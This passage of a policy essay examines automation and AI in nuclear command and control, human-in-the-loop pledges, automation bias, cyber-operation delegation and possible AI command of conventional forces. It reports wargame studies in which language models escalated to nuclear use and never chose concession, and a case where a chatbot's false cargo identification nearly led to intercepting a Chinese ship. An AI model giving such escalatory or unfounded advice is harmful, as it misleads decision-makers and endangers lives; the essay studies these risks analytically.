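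A believable threat may also provoke an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other credible. Language models are a poor substitute for governments, and Payne did not test automatic launch systems, but the results suggest that more credible threats do not always make opponents more cautious.

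### Can automation make leaders more patient?

Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, defended it as a source of restraint. A leader with a few minutes to judge an uncertain warning might fire early for fear of being killed before giving the order. He could instead switch on Perimeter and wait, because retaliation would follow a real attack even if he died. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and nobody would launch.

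A backup system for ordering retaliation would make a leader more willing to wait only if the leader trusted it. Surikov said that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively, and preferred to strike first. Podvig disagrees and describes a force that existed only to retaliate. If Surikov was right, a backup order would not have made leaders much more patient, because they also doubted the missiles and the launch systems. A leader who wanted to destroy enemy missiles before they took off would also have had little reason to wait.

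The other assumption is that the backup itself is unlikely to fire by mistake. Suppose a leader who receives a convincing false alarm has a 5% chance of launching at once, and that a trusted backup cuts this to 1%. If the leader turns the backup on after the alarm and off an hour later, it reduces the total risk as long as the chance of a false trigger in that hour is below 4%. But if it stays on throughout a 30-day crisis with one such alarm, the chance of a false trigger has to stay below roughly 1 in 700 per day. (These figures are illustrative.)

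A short activation is therefore much safer than the plan, discussed in the 1980s, to leave an automatic mode on during a period of tension. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted the command system as a whole to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. That was a goal, not a measurement, and it did not cover false triggers. RAND treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear war might start.

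Requiring both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because one event could cause both. If terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in Moscow, or a Russian weapon exploded there by accident, the sensors would correctly detect an explosion and contact with the leadership would be lost. An automatic system could then attack the United States for something it had not done. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single explosion. An officer in the bunker could make the same choice, but an automatic system could hold back only if its designers had anticipated the case.

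Automatic retaliation would be most attractive to a state whose leaders are easy to kill, whose communications are fragile and whose rulers do not trust their generals with advance permission to launch. States that keep tight control over their weapons until late in a crisis, such as China, fit this description better than Britain, which relies on its submarine captains. However, China has joined the United States, Britain and France in promising limits on automation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Those states would probably also have the least money for reliable sensors and backup links, and conventional bombing could more easily cut off their leaders.

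## What a human in the loop does and does not prevent

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; the exceptions are Israel and North Korea. These promises rule out a fully automatic launch but offer much less protection if software misleads the person who gives the order.

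### What governments have promised

In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Congress adopted a narrower policy in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which states that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". The section does not mention the information behind those decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration renewed the broader promise, pledging to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions.

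The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects these texts and those of other governments.

| State | Main statements | What people are to control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Posture review, 2022; defense act for 2025; report to the Nonproliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decision |
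| Britain | Defense AI strategy and joint paper with the United States and France, 2022 | Political control of the weapons; informing and executing decisions |
| France | Joint paper, 2022, cited again in a 2026 report | Informing and executing decisions |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; "all relevant weapons systems" |
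| Russia | Report to the 2026 treaty conference | Human judgment plays "a decisive role", with oversight by the country's leaders |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comments to the United Nations on military AI | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |

In the best known of these statements, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision and leaves out warning, intelligence and planning.

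The joint paper by Britain, France and the United States is broader, but Shanahan points out that it never mentions AI. Britain does mention AI in its own strategy, where it promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Shanahan also found that the State Department included the nuclear pledge in a draft declaration on military AI but dropped it from the final version.

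In December 2024, commenting on a General Assembly resolution about military AI, Russia called human control important but opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law doesn't define it. In its comments on the same resolution, Pakistan urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle. The three Western nuclear powers and Pakistan endorsed a 2024 document from a military AI summit in South Korea that called human control over nuclear decisions "especially crucial". India and China have not endorsed the summit declarations, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

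"In the loop" has a fairly clear meaning for a launch. The Pentagon's 2012 definition covers weapons that need a person to select and authorize specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action but doesn't have to approve it. Both phrases are much harder to define for "informing" a decision. Nobody approves every satellite reading, and an analyst who skims an AI summary and forwards it could count as a human in the loop.

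SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that it is largely unclear what governments mean by these terms. The Arms Control Association says the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle.

### Where AI enters the process

The launch decision is one step in a long process. The table shows how software could cause harm in each of the five functions of nuclear command, even if only a person can order a launch.

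| Function | Possible use of AI | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managing forces | Predicting which parts will fail | A missile that crews think is ready does not work |
| Planning | Choosing targets and drafting strike options | The president never sees a more limited option |
| Monitoring the situation | Sorting sensor data and intelligence | Officers report an attack that is not happening |
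| Decision-making | Summarizing evidence and comparing options | A summary leaves out the doubts |
| Directing forces | Choosing the route for an order | A valid order arrives late or not at all |

The first and last rows are mostly failures of "always", which the promises of human control hardly address.

The extent of US use of AI in nuclear command and control is only partly public. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. He thought indirect use was "all but certain", because intelligence and conventional military systems also supply information to nuclear commanders. In March 2026, the head of Strategic Command described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers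 of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026).

Both statements can be accurate. The commander was talking about analyzing "vast data streams", and staff could use AI for that without connecting it to the warning displays or the launch order. But his position differed greatly from that of his predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, who had told senators a year earlier that the command "will use" AI to speed up decisions. Cotton had also promised that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

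Some uses of AI seem to carry little risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends AI for planning and for predicting maintenance needs, and Shanahan sees clear value in using it for warhead design and weapon safety. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the government has used AI to test whether a hostile AI system could crack military networks and nuclear codes. Planning is harder to call low-risk because the president chooses from the options that planners prepare.

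AI could also add to the danger even if it isn't used in a country's own command system. If a rival used it to track submarines and mobile missiles, a government might come to doubt that those weapons would survive an attack. Shanahan warns that this would strengthen the incentive to strike first. The argument that a country need not launch quickly because its submarines can retaliate later depends on those submarines staying hidden.

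### What the veto can catch

If an AI system controls the missiles but needs a person's approval to launch them, that person can refuse to act on a false report of an attack. If the system only supplies the warning, the president may believe the false report and give a valid order to strike, even with a human in the loop at every step.

A human veto guards well against a launch that nobody ordered, but it helps prevent mistaken authorized use only if the person can discover that the machine is wrong.

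In 1979 and 1980 officers had such a way, because they could contact the radar and satellite sites and learn that the sensors had detected nothing. Software that merges the two kinds of data before anyone sees them could weaken that check. In the earlier crisis example, radars wrongly confirmed 1% of false satellite alarms, and a confirmed alarm was 99% likely to be real. Now suppose that a satellite alarm leads the merging software to interpret ambiguous radar echoes as missiles, so that it wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms. A confirmed alarm would be only about 83% likely to be real. Roughly one in six would be false instead of one in a hundred, yet the president would hear the same words, that two kinds of sensor agreed. (The 20% is illustrative.)

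More accurate software can even lead people to accept more false warnings:

| | Older system | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False warnings per decade | 10 | 2 |
| Share that officers reject | 99% | 90% |
| False warnings accepted per decade | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In a hypothetical example, improved software makes a fifth as many errors, but officers trust it more and accept a ten times larger share of those errors, so the danger doubles. Improving the software reduces the danger only if officers' trust in it doesn't grow faster than its accuracy.

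### How people treat a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system hasn't flagged it.

In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students carried out a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Students using the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with about 3% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave students a wrong recommendation, they followed it about 65% of the time, although they had accurate instruments that contradicted it.

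The participants were students, and no lives were at stake. Trained officers might do better. But the students could have found the right answer by looking at another dial, while a president with eight minutes to decide may have no comparable way to check a warning. Shanahan expects the bias to be strongest under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, all of which a missile warning would bring.

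The false alarms of the Cold War show that people sometimes do doubt their computers. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 and Stanislav Petrov in 1983 all did, and they had good reason to. Users of an AI system that had worked well for ten years would have much less reason to doubt it, so they might be least likely to question it when a rare error finally came.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had acted on a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI. The intelligence report circulated across the military that spring, during the war with Iran, and identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

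American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Military planes were already in the air when someone found the error, according to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026). Officials called off the operation after determining that the analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

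According to Brittiney V's *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026), a second-hand summary of CNN's story, the analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. If this is right, the second step may have done as much harm as the first, because officers who might have doubted a chatbot's answer received what looked like a colleague's finished assessment.

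Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

The account relies on anonymous sources. Nobody has published the ship's name or its real cargo, and US Central Command did not immediately comment. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators called for inspectors general to investigate. In their letter, the senators trace the false report to Special Operations Command Pacific, but they relied on public accounts they had not independently confirmed.

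If the account is broadly correct, the case supports both sides of the argument about human control. People read the report, planned the operation and could have stopped it at any point, but for some time nobody did. People also eventually caught the mistake, and they had time to do so because intercepting a ship takes hours or days. A missile warning might leave the same officials a few minutes.

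The operation involved no nuclear weapons, and nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. But an ordinary intelligence office, outside any nuclear command system, could have helped start a crisis between two nuclear powers. Restrictions on AI inside NC3 would not have covered that office.

They would not cover a president's own conversations with a chatbot either. A president who consulted one before a nuclear decision would still be the human in the loop. In October 2026 Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House for a briefing on Donald Trump's use of AI. Their letter, described in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026), cites reports that Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president.

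### Language models in simulated crises

If officials do take advice from language models, it matters what the models tend to recommend. Two studies from 2026 tested this in very different ways.

In Payne's 21 simulated crises, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another and against copies of themselves for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

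| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, which pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing.

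GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The deadline was also a final turn, after which whichever side was behind lost, and that is a different kind of pressure from a missile due in ten minutes. Still, the model seemed restrained only in the games without a deadline, so anyone testing such a system would need to include the conditions of a real crisis.

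Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models for single recommendations instead of running games. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each prompt five times to four American and four Chinese models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

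The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. The share of answers recommending either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

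How often models chose nuclear options also depended on the country they were advising. On average, they did so in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The researchers do not call this bias, because some countries plan to threaten nuclear use earlier than others. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for three models by 4 to 8 percentage points.

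The two studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons, partly because Payne counted games and the other study counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with an independent 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a nuclear weapon in about 28% of games that long. That is still far below 64%, so the rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's setup, in which the models were trying to defeat an opponent that was also escalating.

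Neither study can predict what a government would do. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and their results apply only to the versions they tested. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time, so the fixed list of options had forced some of the answers. Payne's models were playing characters in a game with a winner. Neither study included the person who would receive the advice and might ignore it.

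They are better evidence about how such tools could fail. A small change in the prompt, a deadline or chance alone can alter the recommendation. The models in Payne's games also made no concessions. If a model that never proposes backing down drafts the options for a crisis, the president will choose freely, but from a list that leaves out that option.

### Is the promise enough?

Some specialists see little danger that leaders will hand over the launch decision to a machine. Shanahan considers automated launch authority a grave but well-understood risk that is "relatively easy to proscribe". History gives this view some support. Soviet leaders had a design for an automatic trigger and apparently refused to use it, and American presidents have guarded their own authority since 1945. A leader who let a machine launch would give up the most important decision of the office.

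Presidents were reluctant to share the decision, but they accepted predelegation when they feared losing contact with their forces. Leaders can also keep the formal decision while software does more and more of the work that leads up to it. Kimball worries that faster operations will erode human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it.

In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Saltini and Pan (2024) had already argued that the principle was insufficient in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, three weeks after the Biden–Xi statement.

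A fail-safe review would go further by searching the whole command system for ways it could produce a wrongful launch. Shanahan similarly wants studies of how AI in conventional and intelligence systems might influence nuclear decisions, and teams that try to make those systems fail. Such a review might have found the weakness behind the Chinese-ship case, but only if it had covered an intelligence office in a regional command.

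Governments could also demand proof that a system is reliable, as weapon designers do when they aim for less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident. Such proof is much harder to get for warning software. A common statistical rule is that n tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system would produce a serious false warning less than once in a thousand years would therefore take about 3,000 years of operation without one. Simulations would be faster, but engineers could not check them against a real attack.

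Specific rules would be easier to check than a requirement for "meaningful" human control, which inspectors would struggle to measure. Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A government could also require that satellite and radar data reach officers separately before any software combines them, which would preserve the check that worked in 1979. Inspectors could then look for a missing disclosure or a merged data feed.

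Other countries could not easily do the same. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* predicts that agreements restricting AI will be difficult to verify and recommends that states limit themselves instead. A rival can count missile silos from space but can't see whether an officer in a bunker is reading raw radar data or a chatbot's summary of it.

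## Cyber operations as a test of whether nuclear controls spread

Governments have promised human control over nuclear weapons, but other fast weapons come under looser rules. Offensive cyber operations, in which a government breaks into foreign computers to cause disruption or damage, are a useful test of how far nuclear caution spreads. In 2012 Barack Obama required presidential approval for the most serious operations. In 2018 Donald Trump gave much of that power to the secretary of defense.

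### Should commanders get advance permission?

A year before Trump's change, Feaver and Geers asked whether cyber commanders should receive the kind of advance permission Eisenhower gave his generals. They found three similarities that favor it: speed, surprise and specialization.

Malicious code crosses a network at close to the speed of light and can do damage before a commander has collected any evidence. Even predelegating authority to subordinates might be too slow, so some automatic defense is probably inevitable. But an attack can take months or years to plan, and intruders usually work at human speed, through many steps at which defenders might catch them. The need for speed is therefore a strong argument for automating defense but a weak one for automating attacks.

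Cyberattacks are hard to predict, which makes it hard to write advance permission for commanders to respond. Eisenhower could list the attacks that would justify a nuclear response. But antivirus companies were collecting over 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, and the most advanced cyberattacks use flaws that only the attacker knows about, so instructions for cyber commanders would have to be looser.

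Specialization matters because few political leaders understand hacking well enough to judge a proposed operation. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, pointed out that a president can decide to bomb a factory at any time, while a sophisticated cyberattack takes months or years of technical work. Leaders might do better to set goals long before a crisis and leave the methods to specialists.

Two differences weaken the case for predelegation. The first is that attribution, or working out who attacked, is harder in cyber operations. A missile's path shows where it came from, but a hacker can hide behind compromised computers in several countries. In 2008 malicious code got into the US military's classified networks. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence agency, perhaps a Russian one, but could not be sure. The Pentagon responded by banning USB flash drives worldwide, a step that did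 not require knowing who was responsible.

The other difference is impact. Presidents accepted nuclear predelegation as insurance against a catastrophe. Cyber damage is often temporary, so Feaver and Geers thought commanders would have a harder time persuading a president to accept the risk of predelegation. They also expected the rules for cyber commanders to be much looser than those for nuclear commanders, because cyber weapons are less dangerous.

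Feaver and Geers are inconsistent about whether the always/never dilemma applies to cyber operations. In one place they write that it will not apply to cyber "quite like it applies in the nuclear domain", and in others that cyberattacks do not pose it at all, because such attacks do not threaten the country's survival. The milder claim is easier to defend. A commander still wants a cyberweapon to work when ordered and to do nothing otherwise, and Feaver and Geers worry about unauthorized use and unintended effects. But a country can survive a cyberweapon that fails or misfires, so it can accept one that usually works when ordered and rarely acts otherwise.

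They predicted that any advance permission commanders received would probably be for defense, since a defender can block malicious data without knowing who sent it. They added that this permission was even more likely to spread to offense than permission to use nuclear weapons had been.

### Who could approve an operation

| Date | Policy | Who could approve | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
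| October 2012 | Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) | The president, if serious consequences were likely; the secretary of defense, for limited emergency defense | Effects could spread beyond the target |
| August 2018 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) | The secretary of defense, for military operations | Faster decisions |
| August 2026 | Memorandum on cybercrime | The government, for operations that private companies carry out | Access to companies' skills |

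PPD-20, published as the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to cause "significant consequences", which meant loss of life, serious retaliation against the United States, or major damage to property, foreign policy or the economy. The head of the agency planning the operation judged whether it met that test. These rules were more restrictive than the first news coverage suggested, which presented the directive as a loosening. FCW's *New rules for cyber warfare put the military on the offense* (2012) described it as letting the military go on the offensive to stop attacks on American networks.

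Operations below the threshold could go ahead without the president's approval, but the agency had to coordinate with others, which could include the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Policy disputes went through a series of committees up to cabinet level. Officials had to weigh the risk of retaliation, the intelligence an operation might gain or lose, its effect on the stability of the internet, and whether it would set a precedent the United States might regret.

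PPD-20 also predelegated limited authority to the secretary of defense, who could act against an imminent or ongoing attack if there was no time to ask the president and ordinary network defense would not be enough. The response had to be nonlethal, no larger than necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences. Unlike Eisenhower's instructions, PPD-20 still required the president's approval for a drastic response.

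In August 2018 Trump rescinded PPD-20. According to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*, critics said the directive's review process delayed operations unnecessarily, while defenders valued it as a way to think through the possible repercussions of an attack. A White House official told WorkScoop that the new framework was much quicker and gave more authority to "the people who need to actually make those decisions".

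The replacement, NSPM-13, is classified, so outsiders know it mainly from descriptions. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* says it was meant to make it easier for Cyber Command, the military's main cyber force, to carry out offensive operations under the defense secretary's authority. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* reports that the Pentagon could now start operations without first getting White House approval. It is unclear whether the president kept a veto over the most serious operations.

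Other changes around the same time followed the same trend. Borghard and Lonergan of the Army Cyber Institute note that Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May 2018. Legislation from around that time classed cyber operations as a "traditional military activity", according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to 'revaluate' offensive cyber guardrails*.

The Biden administration then reviewed NSPM-13 and considered giving the State Department a larger say. Representative Mike Gallagher objected that withdrawing the delegated authority during operations "risks undermining our national security", SC Media reports. The memorandum remained in force after Biden left office.

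### The position in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 officials wanted to loosen the rules further. At a Senate hearing that May, Tom Cotton asked Katie Sutton, Trump's nominee to run Pentagon cyber policy, whether the United States had spent four years in "a defensive crouch" (DefenseScoop (2025)). Sutton replied that defenses alone would not deter adversaries and said the Pentagon should reevaluate NSPM-13 (Defense One (2025)). In December, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that the White House planned to reexamine the memorandum. No revision has been made public since then.

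The White House released a new national cyber strategy on March 6, 2026. The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* reads it as making offensive operations a routine tool of policy, though it sees this as a continuation of a trend that ran through Biden's presidency. Much of the plan for carrying out the strategy is classified, according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*

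On August 12, 2026, Trump went further and signed a memorandum that lets vetted American companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups online. The government keeps authority over the attacks these companies are able to carry out. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that they must work under federal direction and oversight. Stanciuc's *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (2026) reports that a company needs the government's written approval before it disrupts anything and may not target hackers working for a foreign state.

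Approval no longer seems to be the main limit on military operations. Sutton, by then in office, said in September 2026 that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*). Commanders were asking for more operations than the force could carry out.

### How the prediction did

The order of events fits Feaver and Geers's prediction. Emergency permission for defensive operations came in 2012. Wider delegation for offensive operations followed in 2018, within about a year of their remark that permission would probably spread to offense. Only the offensive step tests the prediction, because the defensive one came before they published.

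The prediction that cyber commanders would struggle to win over political leaders was less accurate. One president delegated the authority, his successor reviewed it without ending it, and officials are now discussing how to extend it.

NSPM-13 also differs from the predelegation they had in mind, which was for emergencies. It is broader because the secretary of defense can approve cyber operations in ordinary times, even when the president is available. But the secretary is a civilian whom the president can dismiss, so this delegation weakens civilian control less than delegation to generals did. It is not public how far down the ranks the secretary can pass this authority.

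### Why central control loosened

Lower stakes explain why leaders were willing to delegate, but not why they did so in 2018, because cyberattacks were no more dangerous in 2012, when Obama chose tighter rules.

Lower stakes alone also do not favor delegation. Suppose that waiting for the president's approval delays a useful operation with probability p, causing a loss L, and that delegating lets a bad operation through with probability q, causing harm H. Delegation is better if pL is greater than qH. If the stakes in cyber operations are a thousandth of those in nuclear war, L and H both shrink by the same factor, and the comparison comes out the same.

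However, a review takes the same amount of the president's time whatever the stakes. If, for illustration, each review took half an hour, ten operations a year would take five hours and a thousand would take 500. A president can expect to decide on nuclear use at most once, but cyber forces operate constantly, so a rule that sends many decisions to the White House soon creates a bottleneck.

Some cyber operations have high stakes, though. Feaver and Geers cite reports of Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and parts of its power grid. PPD-20 sorted operations by their likely consequences, allowing small ones to be delegated and large ones to be kept for the president.

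Slow approval is the reason officials gave most directly, and it fits the timing best. The delay came from meetings between agencies, which took much longer than the few minutes a president has to respond to a missile warning. It still mattered because attackers can lose access to a foreign network if the target fixes the flaw or finds the intruder, whereas a missile is as useful after a month of deliberation as before. If we assume, for illustration, a 5% chance of losing access each week, about 10% of operations would lose access during a two-week review and about 46% during a twelve-week review. The reviews were also meant to stop harmful operations, and nobody outside the government can tell how many they stopped.

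Rivals added to the pressure, mostly by attacking constantly. They were not necessarily quick to respond; Feaver and Geers suggest that Iran waited two years to retaliate for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged its nuclear program. But frequent attacks made American caution look like passivity. In a strategy described in Defense Daily's *New Cyber Command Strategy Emphasizes Offensive Operations*, Cyber Command called its reactive approach "unacceptable" and proposed to stop attacks where they began.

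The most likely explanation combines all three. Rivals' constant activity made delay more harmful, slow approval became the main complaint, and leaders could accept occasional mistakes because the stakes were lower. How much each mattered is uncertain because the policy's text and most of the operations are secret. Even a well-publicized case is hard to judge. Trump said a cyberattack had caused the power cuts during the American operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks could explain them.

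### Delegating to people and to software

The cyber case is good evidence against the idea that American leaders insist on central control of any fast or unfamiliar weapon. They tried partial central control of cyber operations and gave up much of it after six years, although no war or decapitating attack had forced them to.

The 2018 change in authority over cyber operations is much weaker evidence that governments would give command to AI. It moved authority from one group of people to another, and people still planned most of the operations. The secretary of defense could be questioned, overruled or fired. When the government turned to less familiar companies in 2026, it let them do the work but kept the authority to decide. It might treat an AI system the same way.

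There is also no publicly known disaster under the looser rules. Fear of accidents helped tighten nuclear controls, and a cyber operation that went badly wrong might have a similar effect.

Software is likely to gain authority first in cyber defense, where Feaver and Geers thought automation was unavoidable. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Army's cyber command had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, made up of AI agents in roles including network analysts and analytic support. Sutton wants the Pentagon to be "an AI-first organization", but she warns that enemies could corrupt the data its systems learn from.

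## Would the preference carry over to AI command of conventional forces?

When American leaders loosened their control of cyber operations, they handed the authority to other people. Putting an AI system in command of troops, ships and aircraft would go much further, and the nuclear record gives some reason to expect resistance. In full, the argument runs:

1. American institutions give very high priority to preventing unauthorized nuclear use.
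2. They do so for reasons that historians can identify.
3. The same reasons apply to AI command of conventional forces.
4. Institutions apply what they learn from one kind of weapon to others.
5. Therefore American institutions will resist delegating command to AI.

Command here means deciding how to use forces and giving them orders. An AI system has command if it assigns targets and moves units without a person approving each order. Software that recommends targets to an officer does not have command, although the difference is small if the officer approves every recommendation.

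### The first two premises

The first premise is too strong. Officials usually put "never" first when doing so barely reduced readiness, but they often put "always" first when the two demands conflicted directly.

The second premise is true, but it combines the reasons officials wanted tight control with the conditions that made it practical. They wanted it because one unauthorized launch could start a war that destroyed the country, and because civilians did not fully trust generals or allies. It was practical because the weapons sat unused, codes could travel by radio, and submarines could retaliate later. Eisenhower had the reasons without the conditions, and he chose predelegation. The conclusion follows only if both the reasons and the conditions also apply to AI command of conventional forces.

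### Comparing nuclear and conventional forces

| | Nuclear weapons | Conventional forces | Does the nuclear reasoning carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage from one error | Could destroy a city or start a nuclear war | Usually limited to one strike or one unit | Only if one system directs much of the force |
| Frequency of use | Not used in war since 1945 | Constant during a war | No |
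| Cost of failing to act | Enormous, but only if a valid order ever comes | Smaller each time, but forces can pay it every day | Mostly no |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a missile | A strike is final, but a commander can halt an operation | Partly |
| Time available | Minutes under attack; days or more for a first strike | Seconds for air defense; hours or days for most operations | Partly |
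| Possession without use | A coded lock allows it | Forces have to act to be useful | Mostly no |

The biggest practical difference between nuclear and conventional command is how often someone must approve a strike. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. One person approving every strike, working around the clock, would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Twenty officers sharing the work would have had about 29 minutes for each. People can therefore approve strikes at this rate, but only if the authority is spread widely, which is the opposite of the nuclear arrangement.

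Frequency of use also changes how many errors a military will accept. An AI system that chose 1,000 targets a day and got one in a thousand wrong would cause about one mistaken strike a day. No nuclear designer would tolerate that rate. But humans who plan conventional strikes also choose wrong targets, so a commander might adopt the software because it made fewer mistakes than they did.

Waiting for permission does a missile crew no harm on an ordinary day, because no launch order is coming. But a company of soldiers under fire may not survive an hour's wait for permission to shoot back.

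Coded locks would also help less with an AI commander than with nuclear weapons. A locked warhead still deters an enemy who knows that the president can unlock it, but a locked AI commander would be useless because it could not give orders. An AI system could still move drones and search for targets while a person controlled the release of weapons.

A single conventional error can still have large consequences. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that an autonomous weapon might kill American or allied troops or local civilians, and that the host country might then restrict American bases or overflights. He added that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident. Losing a base in wartime would be serious, but diplomats might negotiate its return.

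For most military units, then, the third premise is false. It becomes more plausible as one system takes over more of the force.

### Mission command

Nuclear doctrine calls for central control and central execution. American conventional doctrine favors mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Suppose a general tells a battalion to hold a bridge in order to protect a supply depot. If the enemy starts crossing at a ford two miles downstream, the battalion commander should send troops there without waiting for new orders. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Officers on the spot usually know more than headquarters, and their links to headquarters often fail.

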